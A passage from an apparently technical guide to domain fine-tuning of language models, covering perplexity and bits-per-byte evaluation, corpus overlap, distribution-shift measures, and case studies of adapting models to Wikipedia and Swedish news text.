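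| FineMath-3 | 2.930 (−0.290) | 2.692 (−0.261) | 2.566 (−0.269) | 2.320 (−0.254) | 2.050 (−0.159) |
| CodeParrot | 2.381 (−0.479) | 2.040 (−0.391) | 1.845 (−0.361) | 1.508 (−0.238) | 1.229 (−0.118) |

The loss fell in all 30 cases. For the largest model, perplexity fell from 13.8 to 8.9 on German Wikipedia and from 3.4 to 3.0 on code, which it already predicted well.

Corpora with a higher initial loss did not always show a larger reduction. Arabic Wikipedia had a lower initial loss than FineMath-4 at every model size, yet its loss fell about twice as much. Code had the lowest initial loss at every model size, but in the three smallest models its loss fell more than FineMath-3's did.

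This is expected because training can reduce only the divergence part of the loss, not the entropy. A corpus may have a high initial loss because its text is hard for any model to predict, in which case there is little to gain. The drop in loss is more informative. Since the divergence can't go below zero, it must have been at least that large before training. The largest Pythia model therefore started at least 0.7 nats per token away from Arabic Wikipedia, give or take the sampling error of the held-out text. Someone choosing between corpora would probably learn more from a short trial run on each than from comparing initial losses.

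The peak learning rate varied with model size, so comparisons across the columns need some care. It was highest for the 70-million-parameter model and a tenth of that for the largest. Some of the small reductions in the last column may come from the lower learning rate and not only from a better starting fit.

The random seed had little effect, as the standard deviation of the change across the three runs never exceeded 0.005 nats. But every run used the same held-out windows, so this figure doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of windows. To judge whether a difference of 0.01 nats between two runs is real, a developer can subtract their losses on each window and see how much the differences vary.

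### Losses under different tokenizers

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If two models assign a sentence the same probability, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 40, the second model's loss per token is half the first's.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-2, a model trained on English, on sentences with the same meaning in four languages. Its perplexity was 49.8 in English, 12.2 in Arabic and 9.5 in Russian, which would make it better at Russian than at English. The total loss per sentence gives a more sensible ordering, with 99 nats for English and about 250 for each of the other two. Dividing these totals by the losses per token suggests that GPT-2's tokenizer used about 25 tokens for an English sentence and 100 or more for its Arabic or Russian translation. Many of the Arabic and Russian tokens are fragments of letters, and the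 second half of a letter is easy to predict from the first.

Tokenization probably also affects the Arabic row of the Pythia table. Chaitanya and colleagues use initial loss as a proxy for distance from the pretraining data. By that proxy, Arabic Wikipedia is closer to Pythia's mostly English data than FineMath-4 is, which is hard to believe. The initial loss is more likely low because the tokenizer splits Arabic text into small pieces, and the large reductions in loss are consistent with this.

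The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, since that number doesn't depend on the tokenizer. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes one. Dividing by $\ln 2$ also converts nats to bits:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

A model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token, on text that averages 4.4 bytes per token, has a loss of 0.5 nats per byte, or about 0.72 bits per byte. If a second model has a loss of 2.4 nats per token on the same text, but its tokenizer averages 5 bytes per token, its loss is about 0.69 bits per byte, so it fits the text better despite its higher loss per token.

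*Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to a small validation set from the training of Olmo 3. The set contains 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. A developer could measure loss on a mixture like this, as well as on the target corpus, to see how fine-tuning changes the loss on general text.

Bits per byte can vary with the tokenizer even when models have learned nothing. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for untrained models that gave every token the same probability. On English web text, the result depended on vocabulary size and was best at around 24,000 tokens. Vocabularies are built to give common strings their own tokens, so even a uniform guess over the vocabulary favours ordinary text. They also examined a set of trained models that had the same layers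 and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, bits per byte on the benchmark's own text was only weakly related to the benchmark score, with correlations between −0.30 and +0.02. Lower bits per byte is better, so a strong relationship would have been close to −1.

The measure also fails for comparisons across languages. *Apples to Apples?* points out that scripts such as Khmer typically need three bytes per character, so the same total loss gives a lower loss per byte. The paper recommends comparing total loss on translations of the same text, but few people fine-tuning on a corpus will have such translations.

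Per-token loss is enough to compare one model before and after fine-tuning on the same held-out text if the tokenizer hasn't changed, because converting to bits per byte multiplies both losses by the same constant. A developer needs bits per byte when choosing between base models from different families, or after adding domain terms to the vocabulary.

### Overlap between corpora

It is also possible to compare two bodies of text without running a model at all. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and n-gram coverage is the share of distinct n-grams in the text of interest that also occur in the training corpus:

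$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t|}$$

$N_t$ is the set of n-grams in the text of interest and $N_c$ is the set in the corpus. If the text is "the ferry leaves at noon" and the corpus is "the ferry leaves at dawn", three of the text's four two-word sequences also occur in the corpus, so the coverage is 0.75.

KL divergence works poorly on n-gram counts, even though it compares frequencies and not just presence. Most long sequences are rare, so a text can easily contain an n-gram that is missing from the corpus. Even one such n-gram makes the divergence infinite, because its corpus probability is zero.

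Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, tested whether coverage predicts the benefit of further pretraining. They started from BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and trained a separate copy on each of seven corpora, including film reviews, tweets, news and medical abstracts. They measured how useful each copy's internal representations were for nine classification tasks. Training on an unrelated corpus sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. How well the corpus covered the task's text predicted the gain fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.74 when they scored the representations by training simple classifiers on a few labelled examples, and 0.55 when they measured how well clusters of similar texts matched the task's labels.

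The result supports using overlap to shortlist corpora when the developer has a sample of the text the model is meant to handle. The experiment did not measure next-token loss, so it doesn't show that overlap predicts how much that loss falls. Coverage also grows with corpus size, because a larger corpus contains more distinct n-grams, and these corpora ranged from 56,000 to 100 million words. Some of the correlation may therefore come from larger corpora being more useful in general. Comparing samples of equal size would avoid this problem.

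### How far the model has moved

After training, the held-out loss shows how much closer the model has come to the corpus. It gives little information about where in the text the predictions changed, and none about changes on text outside the corpus. To measure these changes, the developer runs the base and tuned models on the same contexts and computes the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, using the earlier formula with the tuned model's probabilities in place of the corpus's.

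In the example of "The minister", four training steps raised the probability of "said" from 0.20 to 0.52. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is about a quarter of a nat, while the divergence of the corpus from the model fell by 0.375 over the same steps. These figures needn't match, because the first measures how far the model moved from the base model and the second measures how much closer it came to the corpus. Calculating the tuned model's divergence from the base model doesn't require a correct next token, so it works on any context, including general text where the developer hopes for little change. Researchers also use this divergence to predict forgetting.

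To study what chat training changes, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure that is coarser than an average divergence but easier to picture. The researchers had a chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. They labelled the position unshifted if the base model also ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. "Said" in the example above would be marginal, since it rises from third place to first.

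For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, meaning that the chat model's token was also the base model's most probable one. At 92.2 percent of positions, the token was in the base model's top three. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. The two models diverged most at the start of an answer and less as it went on, as one would expect if training mainly makes some kinds of text more likely and others less. But at every position the chat model had written the preceding part of the answer, and the base model might have produced a quite different answer on its own.

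In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to continued pretraining on medical and mathematical text. They compared ordinary full training with their own technique, also called ADEPT, which duplicates the layers that matter least for general text and trains only the duplicates. They counted shifts on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same three categories for training on synthetic reasoning data based on code, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages of token positions.

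| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, full training | 75.59 | 18.80 | 5.61 |
| Medical text, ADEPT | 88.78 | 9.04 | 2.18 |
| Mathematical text, full training | 85.45 | 10.18 | 4.37 |
| Mathematical text, ADEPT | 91.51 | 7.25 | 1.24 |
| Code reasoning, supervised fine-tuning | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Code reasoning, reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 4.7 | 0.2 |

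Full training on medical text changed the top token at about a quarter of positions, mostly to one that the base model had already ranked second or third. ADEPT's smaller shift doesn't seem to mean that the model learned less. On the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, ADEPT scored 50.75 on a medical exam against 48.45 for full training, and 62.80 against 59.44 on MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues also list the words that shifted most. These were medical terms such as "diagnosis" and "therapy" under ADEPT, but a mix including "Registered", "median" and a marker for the end of a chat turn under full training. The lists are suggestive, but they order words by the base model's rank divided by the tuned model's rank. The tuned model's rank is always 1 when it takes its most probable token, so the words at the top are those the base model ranked lowest, even if they rarely shifted.

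Token ranks can exaggerate a change in probabilities or hide it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.32, a tiny adjustment can swap their ranks. A token whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.95 may have ranked first both before and after training. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, which is where near-ties are common. Reporting the divergence with the ranks guards against both errors. For a model trained on a raw corpus, it makes sense to compute both measures on held-out passages from that corpus and on unrelated text, since a good result would be large shifts on the held-out passages and small ones on the unrelated text.

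### What perplexity misses

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, whether it is a drug name or a comma. Suppose specialist terms make up 2 percent of a corpus. One training run lowers the loss on those terms by 2.5 nats and on everything else by 0.05. Another doesn't change the loss on the terms but lowers it on everything else by 0.10. The average loss falls by about 0.1 nats in both runs, so the resulting perplexities are almost the same, although only the first run taught the model the terminology.

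Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, built an alternative that scores a model only on specialist terms. Their program extracts keywords from the abstracts of scientific papers, finds sentences related to each keyword, and cuts each sentence off just before a term typical of the field. One prompt about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the correct continuation is "Replay". The score is the average rank the model gives the correct term, leaving out the highest and lowest fifth of the ranks.

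To test the benchmark, the researchers continued pretraining Llama2-7B on 12 subjects in sequence, from least to most similar to artificial intelligence. After each subject, they measured the model's knowledge of artificial intelligence. Their reference was a separate set of prompts written by Claude Sonnet 4. The term ranks followed the reference results, getting worse during the unrelated subjects and recovering as the subjects became more similar. Perplexity on text from the field showed no clear relation to the reference results, and the researchers call it an "often misleading proxy" for a model's knowledge.

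The evidence is good enough to call perplexity alone a poor test of domain knowledge, but mainly for following one model through continued training and for comparing chat models. Perplexity agreed well with the reference when comparing six different base models on economics. The headline correlation of 0.99 with 281 textbook prompts comes from only six models, and both sets of prompts use the same kind of rank score, which makes agreement more likely. Completing a term also shows fairly little knowledge, since a model could learn that "Replay" follows "Experience" without being able to explain either word.

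Held-out loss is still worth measuring for someone fine-tuning on a corpus, but it is more informative when computed separately for specialist terms, names, numbers and ordinary words. This takes little extra work because the program already has a loss for every token.

### Contaminated held-out text

All of these measurements assume that the held-out text is new to the model, but even a properly split corpus often has copies of the same passage on both sides of the split. News agencies sell the same story to many papers, forum users quote each other at length, and encyclopedias repeat whole paragraphs across related articles. The model can memorize such a passage in training and then predict it almost perfectly in the test. If 5 percent of the held-out tokens lie in these copies and their loss drops from 2.5 to 0.5 nats, the average loss falls by 0.1 nats even if the model has learned nothing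 that applies to new text. The developer may also train for too long, because the held-out loss keeps falling after the loss on new text has started to rise.

Text that was already in the base model's pretraining data causes the opposite error. It makes the loss before fine-tuning too low, so the improvement looks smaller than it would on new text. CodeParrot may be an example, since it comes from GitHub and the Pile already contained GitHub code. Pythia's low initial loss on CodeParrot is probably due in part to general training on Python, and may also be due in part to training on the same files, but we can't tell from the published losses how much each contributes.

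Removing exact duplicates misses copies that differ only by a changed headline or a corrected typo. Overlap in long n-grams can reveal these. Two independent articles share many pairs of words but hardly ever a run of a dozen or more, so a held-out document that shares several such runs with the training text is probably a near-copy. The split should also keep each natural unit whole, such as a forum thread or all versions of a news story, which prevents much of the leakage before any search for duplicates.

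None of these steps removes text that the base model was already trained on, since few developers publish their pretraining data. Sharma and colleagues argue that their benchmark avoids contamination because anyone can regenerate it from fresh documents, but this works only if the documents weren't in the model's training data. Their own prompts came from papers in RedPajama, a public collection of training data, so some of the models they tested had probably been trained on those papers. Text written after the base model's data collection ended is safer, although it can still quote or copy older material.

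## Choosing encyclopedic text

Wikipedia is the usual source of encyclopedic text, and nearly every base model has already trained on it. Fine-tuning on it can still change a model, but some parts of the text take much more training to learn than others.

Encyclopedia articles have a highly regular style. They use an impersonal third person, open with a sentence that defines the subject, and continue through sections with predictable headings. A model learns these patterns quickly because they recur in every article. The content is much less regular, since articles are full of names, dates and figures and usually state each fact only once, or twice if the opening summary repeats it. One pass over a million articles gives a model a million examples of how an article begins, but perhaps only one statement of who edited a particular film.

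Pretraining leaves many encyclopedic facts unlearned. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied about 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent, of Olmo 3's pretraining text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 7 percent of 3,449 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The questions come from SimpleQA, which was designed to be hard for language models, so the result reflects knowledge of obscure facts more than knowledge of Wikipedia as a whole.

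Further training on Wikipedia can make a model more likely to write like an encyclopedia, or help it recall more of what the articles contain. It can also expose the model to articles written since pretraining, or to editions in other languages.

### A learned offset at the start of a document

Qiao (2026), in *A Better Start for Language Models*, tested how far he could shift a model's predictions toward Wikipedia text without changing its weights. Before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Qiao trained an offset, a list of the same length, and added it to the embedding at the first position of a document. In most experiments he trained a separate offset for each of the first five positions, though one position gave most of the benefit. He used the ordinary next-token loss on up to a few hundred documents.

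The table shows perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text with offsets at five positions.

| Model | Without offset | With offset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.71 | 31.87 | −8.2% |
| Mamba-790M | 23.62 | 20.13 | −14.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 21.43 | 17.96 | −16.2% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 18.86 | 13.90 | −26.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.10 | 12.44 | −22.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.17 | 7.59 | −25.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.58 | 9.82 | −27.7% |
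| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.88 | 11.31 | −24.0% |

These are single runs, but five repeats on each of four models gave average reductions of 20 to 23.5 percent. A shorter test on Llama-3.1-70B gave a 23 percent reduction.

The offsets might only have made typical opening words more likely. To check this, Qiao trained a control that adjusted the output logits directly at the first position or the first five. Adjusting logits can't affect later predictions on held-out text, because the model's input is the actual text regardless of what it predicted, whereas an offset can change the internal calculations that later positions use. The best logit adjustment lowered perplexity by 0.6 percent on Mamba-2.8B and 7.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, while the five-position offsets lowered it by about 24 percent on both in the same test. Counting only the tokens after position five, the offsets still lowered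 perplexity by 22.5 and 17.5 percent, respectively.

The benefit also lasts well beyond the next few words. When Qiao split the text into separate chunks for a Mamba model, the reduction was 39 percent for 16-token chunks and about 23 percent for 500-token chunks. These reductions correspond to decreases of about 0.49 nats per token over the first 16 tokens and 0.26 over all 500, which implies a decrease of about 0.25 nats per token after the sixteenth.

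This is hard to explain as a correction to the model's initial estimate of the document type. In the mixture account described earlier, changing the starting weights can lower the loss by only a fixed number of nats per document. A reduction of 0.26 nats per token over 500 tokens is 130 nats, which would require the base model to start with a weight on encyclopedic text of less than one in $10^{56}$. It seems more likely that models don't fully adjust to a genre from context alone, and that the offset keeps their predictions closer to encyclopedic text throughout the document.

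The offset used for Mamba-2.8B has 2,560 numbers, too few to store much of what the articles say. Comparing offsets with LoRA therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between a base model and Wikipedia comes from uncertainty about the kind of document and its conventions. A well-tuned LoRA lowered perplexity by 31.7 percent on Mamba-2.8B and 27.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. In terms of loss, the best offsets achieved about two thirds of that gain on Mamba and a little over 70 percent on Llama. The share would probably be smaller for a long training run on the whole encyclopedia, which has more facts to learn.

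The result may also be specific to WikiText-103, the standard collection of Wikipedia articles that Qiao used. Its text has unusual formatting, including spaces around punctuation and "@-@" in place of hyphens, and some of the gain could come from that formatting. On Mamba-2.8B, offsets trained for code, books and general web text lowered perplexity on their own kind of text by only 1.6, 1.9 and 3.3 percent. Repeating the experiment on ordinary Wikipedia text would show how much of the effect comes from encyclopedic writing.

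### Why a model can fit an article and not answer questions about it

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 on the opening sections of 256 film articles from Wikipedia's 2023 category. They repeated the text until perplexity was close to 1, so the model could recite it almost perfectly. The 7-billion-parameter model then answered 27.6 percent of questions about the articles correctly, up from 9.5 percent before training. Instruction tuning raised this to 30.3 percent. The original model scored 72.2 percent when it had the article in its prompt.

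The article on the film *Oppenheimer* shows what goes wrong. It says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in the middle of a paragraph, without repeating the film's title. Training raises the probability

$$p(\text{Jennifer Lame} \mid \text{article so far, "Editing was handled by"})$$

but answering the question requires a high value for

$$p(\text{Jennifer Lame} \mid \text{"Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?"})$$

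The loss on the article includes only the first of these probabilities. The second can rise only through spillover between contexts, and the two contexts share few words. Once the model can predict the name from the article's exact wording, the gradient at that position is close to zero, so repeating the sentence adds little. Next-token training also works in only one direction, so a model that learns to predict the editor's name from the preceding text is not directly trained to predict the film from the editor's name.

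Jiang and colleagues improved the result by teaching the model how people ask for facts before it read the new articles. They trained it first on questions and answers about other films, then on those questions together with the articles they came from, and finally on the test articles. The smaller model's score rose to 48.1 percent. The version with 70 billion weights scored 62.7 percent, compared with 46.4 percent when instruction tuning came last.

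Style is much easier to teach than facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sporting events in 2024, after its original training data ended. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 11 percent of questions about these events. In a parallel experiment, they trained versions of the model to reply in ten different tones, such as formal or sarcastic. Another model matched 96 percent of the replies to the right tone.

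Zhao and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't entirely fair. Learning a tone takes far less information than learning hundreds of facts, and the tone test used the same conversational format as the training data. The researchers then ran nearly 4,000 experiments that varied these factors separately. Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective formats for teaching facts, and question-answer pairs were among the best. Numerical facts were harder to teach than categorical ones, which matters for text full of dates and statistics. The training sets were small, mostly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the pattern may differ in continued pretraining on a large corpus.

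### Restating facts in many forms

If a model ties a fact too closely to one sentence, one remedy is to vary the text that leads up to the fact. The easiest way is to corrupt the input. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, replaced random input tokens with other tokens but trained the model to predict the original text. They made new replacements on every pass, so the model never saw exactly the same context twice. On questions about obscure Wikipedia subjects, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 10.8 percent before training, 12.4 after ordinary training and 20.2 after training with random replacements. The articles contained the same facts in both training runs, which suggests that dependence on exact wording was a large part of the problem.

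Rewriting an article can put the film's title next to the editor's name, reverse their order, or state the fact as the answer to a question. Each version trains the model to produce the fact in another context.

In a method they call Active Reading, Lin and colleagues had a language model decide how to do the rewriting. They gave it an article and asked for ways to study it, which might include making a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones, or writing quiz questions. They then gave it the article again with one of those strategies to carry out. In one version they asked for general study strategies, and in another they told the model to prepare for a trivia competition.

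They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps on each kind of text, with 10 percent general web text mixed in. The three rewriting methods (paraphrasing, generating questions and Active Reading) each produced about 4 billion words from the same articles. The table shows the percentage of the 3,449 questions answered correctly.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9 |
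| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 |
| Active Reading, for a trivia competition | 66.3 |
| None, with the article in the prompt | 65.9 |

Models trained with Active Reading answered about four times as many questions correctly as models given plain fine-tuning on the same articles. They also matched the base model's score when it had the article in its prompt. That is a fairly low standard, since a 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with the article in its prompt scored 90.6 percent.

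Lin and colleagues think Active Reading led to a higher score than the generated questions and answers because its text was more varied. They checked 100 test questions to see whether Active Reading had also covered more of the tested facts, and found that the generated questions and answers covered slightly more.

A later study, *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that variety helped even when the amount of text stayed the same. The researchers used seven fixed instructions to rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages as, for example, a case study, a discussion between two readers, or a teacher's explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results and asked it 974 questions about the passages. With 22 million tokens in each case, the model answered 87.7 percent correctly when trained on rewrites from all seven instructions, and between 79.0 and 85.5 percent when trained on rewrites from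 just one, depending on the instruction.

The amount of text also mattered. With 120 million tokens, 4,000 times the length of the original passages, the seven instructions reached 91.3 percent and Active Reading 90.3 percent, a difference too small to favour either method. Simple rephrasing reached 86.9 percent, far better than paraphrasing did in Lin and colleagues' test. The questions in that test were more obscure and came from many more articles, so the benefit of elaborate rewriting may depend on how hard the facts are to learn.

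The gains also become harder to keep as the number of articles grows. The articles behind Lin and colleagues' questions make up only about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, the score on the original questions fell substantially. It recovered when they raised the learning rate thirtyfold, mixed in much more general text and trained for far longer. Before the score recovered, the model often gave plausible but wrong answers drawn from the right article. For example, when asked who won an award in 2010, it named another year's winner.

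They then applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles and trained WikiExpert-8B on 8 trillion tokens, half of them general text. That is more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining. The score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, above the 17.1 percent of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The score on Natural Questions, whose questions are more typical, rose by only about two points. The score on school arithmetic problems fell from 54.4 to 48.6, and on a set of short programming tasks from 48.0 to 39.4.

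Rewriting also affects style, since most of these rewrites are dialogues, quizzes and study notes. A developer who wants a model to write encyclopedic prose should train it on the articles themselves, but teaching it the facts requires the rewritten forms. To get both, the developer can mix the two and measure style and factual knowledge separately.

### Wikipedia in midtraining

Wikipedia is too small to make up much of a modern pretraining corpus, so some developers give it a larger share of the midtraining mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up about 0.1 percent of the pretraining text but 7.1 percent of the 50-billion-token midtraining mix for the 7-billion-weight model. For the larger models, they made up 3.6 percent of the 100-billion-token mix and 4.9 percent of the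 300-billion-token mix. The 300-billion-token mix repeated the whole collection four times.

After midtraining, the 7-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions rose from 29.0 to 36.9. The whole gain can't be credited to Wikipedia, because the mix also contained filtered web pages, academic papers, instructions and mathematics. The learning rate also fell to zero during this stage, which helps by itself. In an earlier test, continuing with the original pretraining mix while lowering the learning rate raised the average on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks from 69.6 to 74.0, and the best of the new mixes reached 75.7. Walsh and colleagues did not report a run that removed only Wikipedia.

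Olmo 3's midtraining mix, by contrast, lists no raw Wikipedia text as a source. Its only listed Wikipedia material is a set of questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, which supplies 3 billion tokens, or 3 percent of the mix. The developers compared a 10-billion-token run that included this material with a run on web text alone. Adding the material raised the average on a group of question-answering benchmarks by nearly two points, mostly on tests that provide a passage and ask about it. This suggests that the questions improved reading comprehension, but it is little evidence of whether the model remembered more of Wikipedia.

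### Wikipedia in other languages

When the Wikipedia edition is not in English, a fall in loss reflects both genre and language. Pythia's gains on the German, Chinese and Arabic editions in the earlier table can't be credited to genre alone, because a mostly English model could have improved nearly as much by training on any text in those languages. Qiao's offset experiments don't separate these effects either, because he left multilingual tests to future work.

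A developer can separate the two effects by training one copy of the model on the Wikipedia edition and another on the same amount of general text in the same language, then testing both on held-out Wikipedia articles. Suppose training on general German text lowers the loss on these articles by 0.8 nats per token, while training on German Wikipedia lowers it by 1.0. Roughly 0.8 nats of the gain would come from better German and 0.2 from encyclopedic style and subject matter. The general text should contain no copies of Wikipedia articles, or the effect of style and subject matter will look too small.

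It also helps to test the Wikipedia-trained copy on German news or forum posts. If the loss falls there almost as much as it does on held-out articles, the model has mainly learned German. If it falls much less, the model has learned a narrower kind of German, and the developer should add other German text unless the model will only ever write encyclopedia articles.

A program called Lsjbot wrote a large share of the articles in the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia, mostly short, template-based entries on species and places. A model can predict these entries easily after a little training, so the average loss may fall sharply even if the model has learned little about the language. Reporting the loss on them separately, or removing most of them before training, avoids this problem.

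## Choosing news

News, like encyclopedic text, is mostly edited third-person prose full of names, dates and figures. But encyclopedia editors revise an article when its subject changes, while a newspaper publishes a new article and leaves the old one in the archive. A news corpus therefore contains reports from thousands of different days, and much of it is out of date.

A typical news report opens with a headline and a lead, a short first paragraph that gives the main event. Details follow in roughly decreasing order of importance. Reporters attribute most claims to a source, and they often give times relative to the day of publication, such as "on Tuesday" or "last month". As with encyclopedia articles, a model should learn these patterns well before the facts. At that stage it can write convincing attributions but is likely to invent quotations.

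Near-copies in news archives distort both training and the held-out loss. If 30 local papers print the same agency report, each of its sentences counts 30 times toward the training loss.

### Cleaning a newspaper archive

In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) adapted language models to Swedish journalism. They started with 21.7 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works. The articles date from 1991 to 2026 and come from daily, evening, financial and local papers as well as magazines.

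They first removed links, advertisements, bylines and stray computer code, but kept fact boxes, tables and lists. They then dropped articles that had no headline, had fewer than 20 words or were probably not in Swedish. The largest group they excluded was articles that programs had generated from templates, such as sports results, property sales and weather forecasts. A model learns little from such texts, or from the template entries in Swedish Wikipedia. They also dropped press releases, public records, obituaries and birthday greetings.

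Comparing every pair among 20 million articles to find near-copies would take about 200 trillion comparisons, so the researchers first used MinHash, which gives each text a short fingerprint. Texts that share many word sequences tend to have matching fingerprints. The researchers compared only the matching pairs in full, counting the single-character edits needed to turn one article into the other. If the edits were less than 20 percent of the length, they treated the two as duplicates. They then grouped the duplicates, so if A was a duplicate of B and B of C, all three went into one group. They kept only the longest article in each group.

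About a third of the articles disappeared in this process. The remaining 14.6 million contain 8.5 billion tokens, or about 580 tokens each.

### News alone and news in a mixture

To test the results, Borggren and colleagues built a benchmark of six editorial tasks. In three of them, the model writes a headline, a lead or a bullet-point summary for an article, and its score depends on how much the wording overlaps with what the journalists wrote. In the topic task, the model identifies which of 19 subjects an article belongs to, and in the entity task, it names the people, places and organizations central to the article. The last task is a multiple-choice quiz on general knowledge that leaves out questions whose answers change over time. The researchers kept the test articles out of the training data.

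They trained Ministral 3 3B, a base model with 3 billion weights, on eight mixtures. One contained only news. The others added code, English text, general Swedish text or some combination of these, with each addition making up 10 percent of the tokens. Mixing in text like the original training data is called replay. Ministral's developers haven't published its training data, so the researchers took the additions from Common Corpus, an open collection, instead. Every run had the same number of steps, about one pass through the news.

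| Task | Base model | News alone | News with code, English and Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 18.62 | 20.61 | 20.73 |
| Lead | 26.24 | 25.37 | 26.83 |
| Summary | 42.28 | 39.42 | 42.24 |
| Topic | 70.39 | 52.49 | 70.44 |
| Entity | 29.80 | 23.68 | 29.28 |
| Quiz | 51.07 | 60.30 | 59.40 |
| **Average** | **39.73** | **36.98** | **41.48** |

Training on news alone lowered the average score on tasks taken from journalism. The whole drop came from the topic task, since the other five together improved slightly. The model may have become worse at following the topic task's multiple-choice format, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the quiz is also multiple choice and its score rose nine points.

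The full mixture contained 30 percent less news but kept almost all of the quiz gain and restored the topic score. Most of its advantage over news alone therefore came from preventing losses. About four fifths of its improvement over the base model came from the quiz.

The other mixtures scored between 39.02 and 41.34. Adding any one kind of text brought the average back to about 40, while adding English and Swedish without code left it below the base model. Each mixture had only one training run, so differences of about a point may be noise. The difference between news alone and the full mixture is more convincing because the topic score changed so much.

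### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the larger model

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-weight version of Ministral 3 on the full mixture for about four passes, once by updating every weight and once with LoRA. The last row of the table is the average on seven Swedish tasks from EuroEval, a general benchmark.

| Task | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 18.35 | 21.58 | 21.29 |
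| Lead | 25.79 | 29.88 | 31.07 |
| Summary | 42.49 | 43.76 | 44.35 |
| Topic | 72.84 | 72.40 | 68.93 |
| Entity | 29.97 | 28.34 | 29.81 |
| Quiz | 60.12 | 68.86 | 71.36 |
| **Editorial average** | **41.59** | **44.14** | **44.47** |
| **General Swedish average** | **58.73** | **45.86** | **57.39** |

Both methods improved headlines, leads and quiz answers. The gain on summaries is within the margin of error, because that test has only 100 articles. Neither method improved the topic or entity scores. Borggren and colleagues suggest there may be no particularly journalistic way to classify a text or pick out names, so a model can learn little about these tasks from news.

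Knowledge improved more than the experiments with Wikipedia would suggest. On a separate set of questions about Sweden, the score doubled from 20.62 to 40.82 with full fine-tuning and 42.24 with LoRA. The Wikipedia articles in the mixture's general Swedish text can't be the main cause, because the smaller model's score on these questions also doubled after training on news alone. A likely reason is that newspapers cover the same people and places for years and describe them in new words each time. Repeated coverage may naturally provide the variety that developers create by rewriting encyclopedia articles in many forms.

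On the general benchmark, full fine-tuning lowered the score on exam questions from 58.10 to 30.62 and the score on common-sense reasoning from 43.68 to 17.66. Language models translated both tests into Swedish, and the researchers suspect that such tests measure Swedish ability poorly. Translation can't explain the whole decline, because the same model also got worse at recognizing names and judging whether sentences are grammatical, and those tests use text originally written in Swedish. With LoRA, however, the grammar score rose from 51.70 to 59.85.

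LoRA gave the same benefit on editorial tasks with little of the harm. The difference may come partly from how far the weights moved. In the smaller models, full fine-tuning moved them more than twice as far from their original values as LoRA did. All runs used the same peak learning rate, and a lower one might have made full fine-tuning less harmful. The study also covers only one model family, which already handled Swedish well.

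### Restoring the ability to follow instructions

The news models are base models, so they don't reliably follow instructions. To change this without more training, the researchers used an instruct vector, which is the difference between the weights of Ministral's instruction-tuned version and those of its base version. They added it to the weights of the news model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{news}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

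This is the same arithmetic that Guerra and colleagues used for drilling reports, with the terms in a different order.

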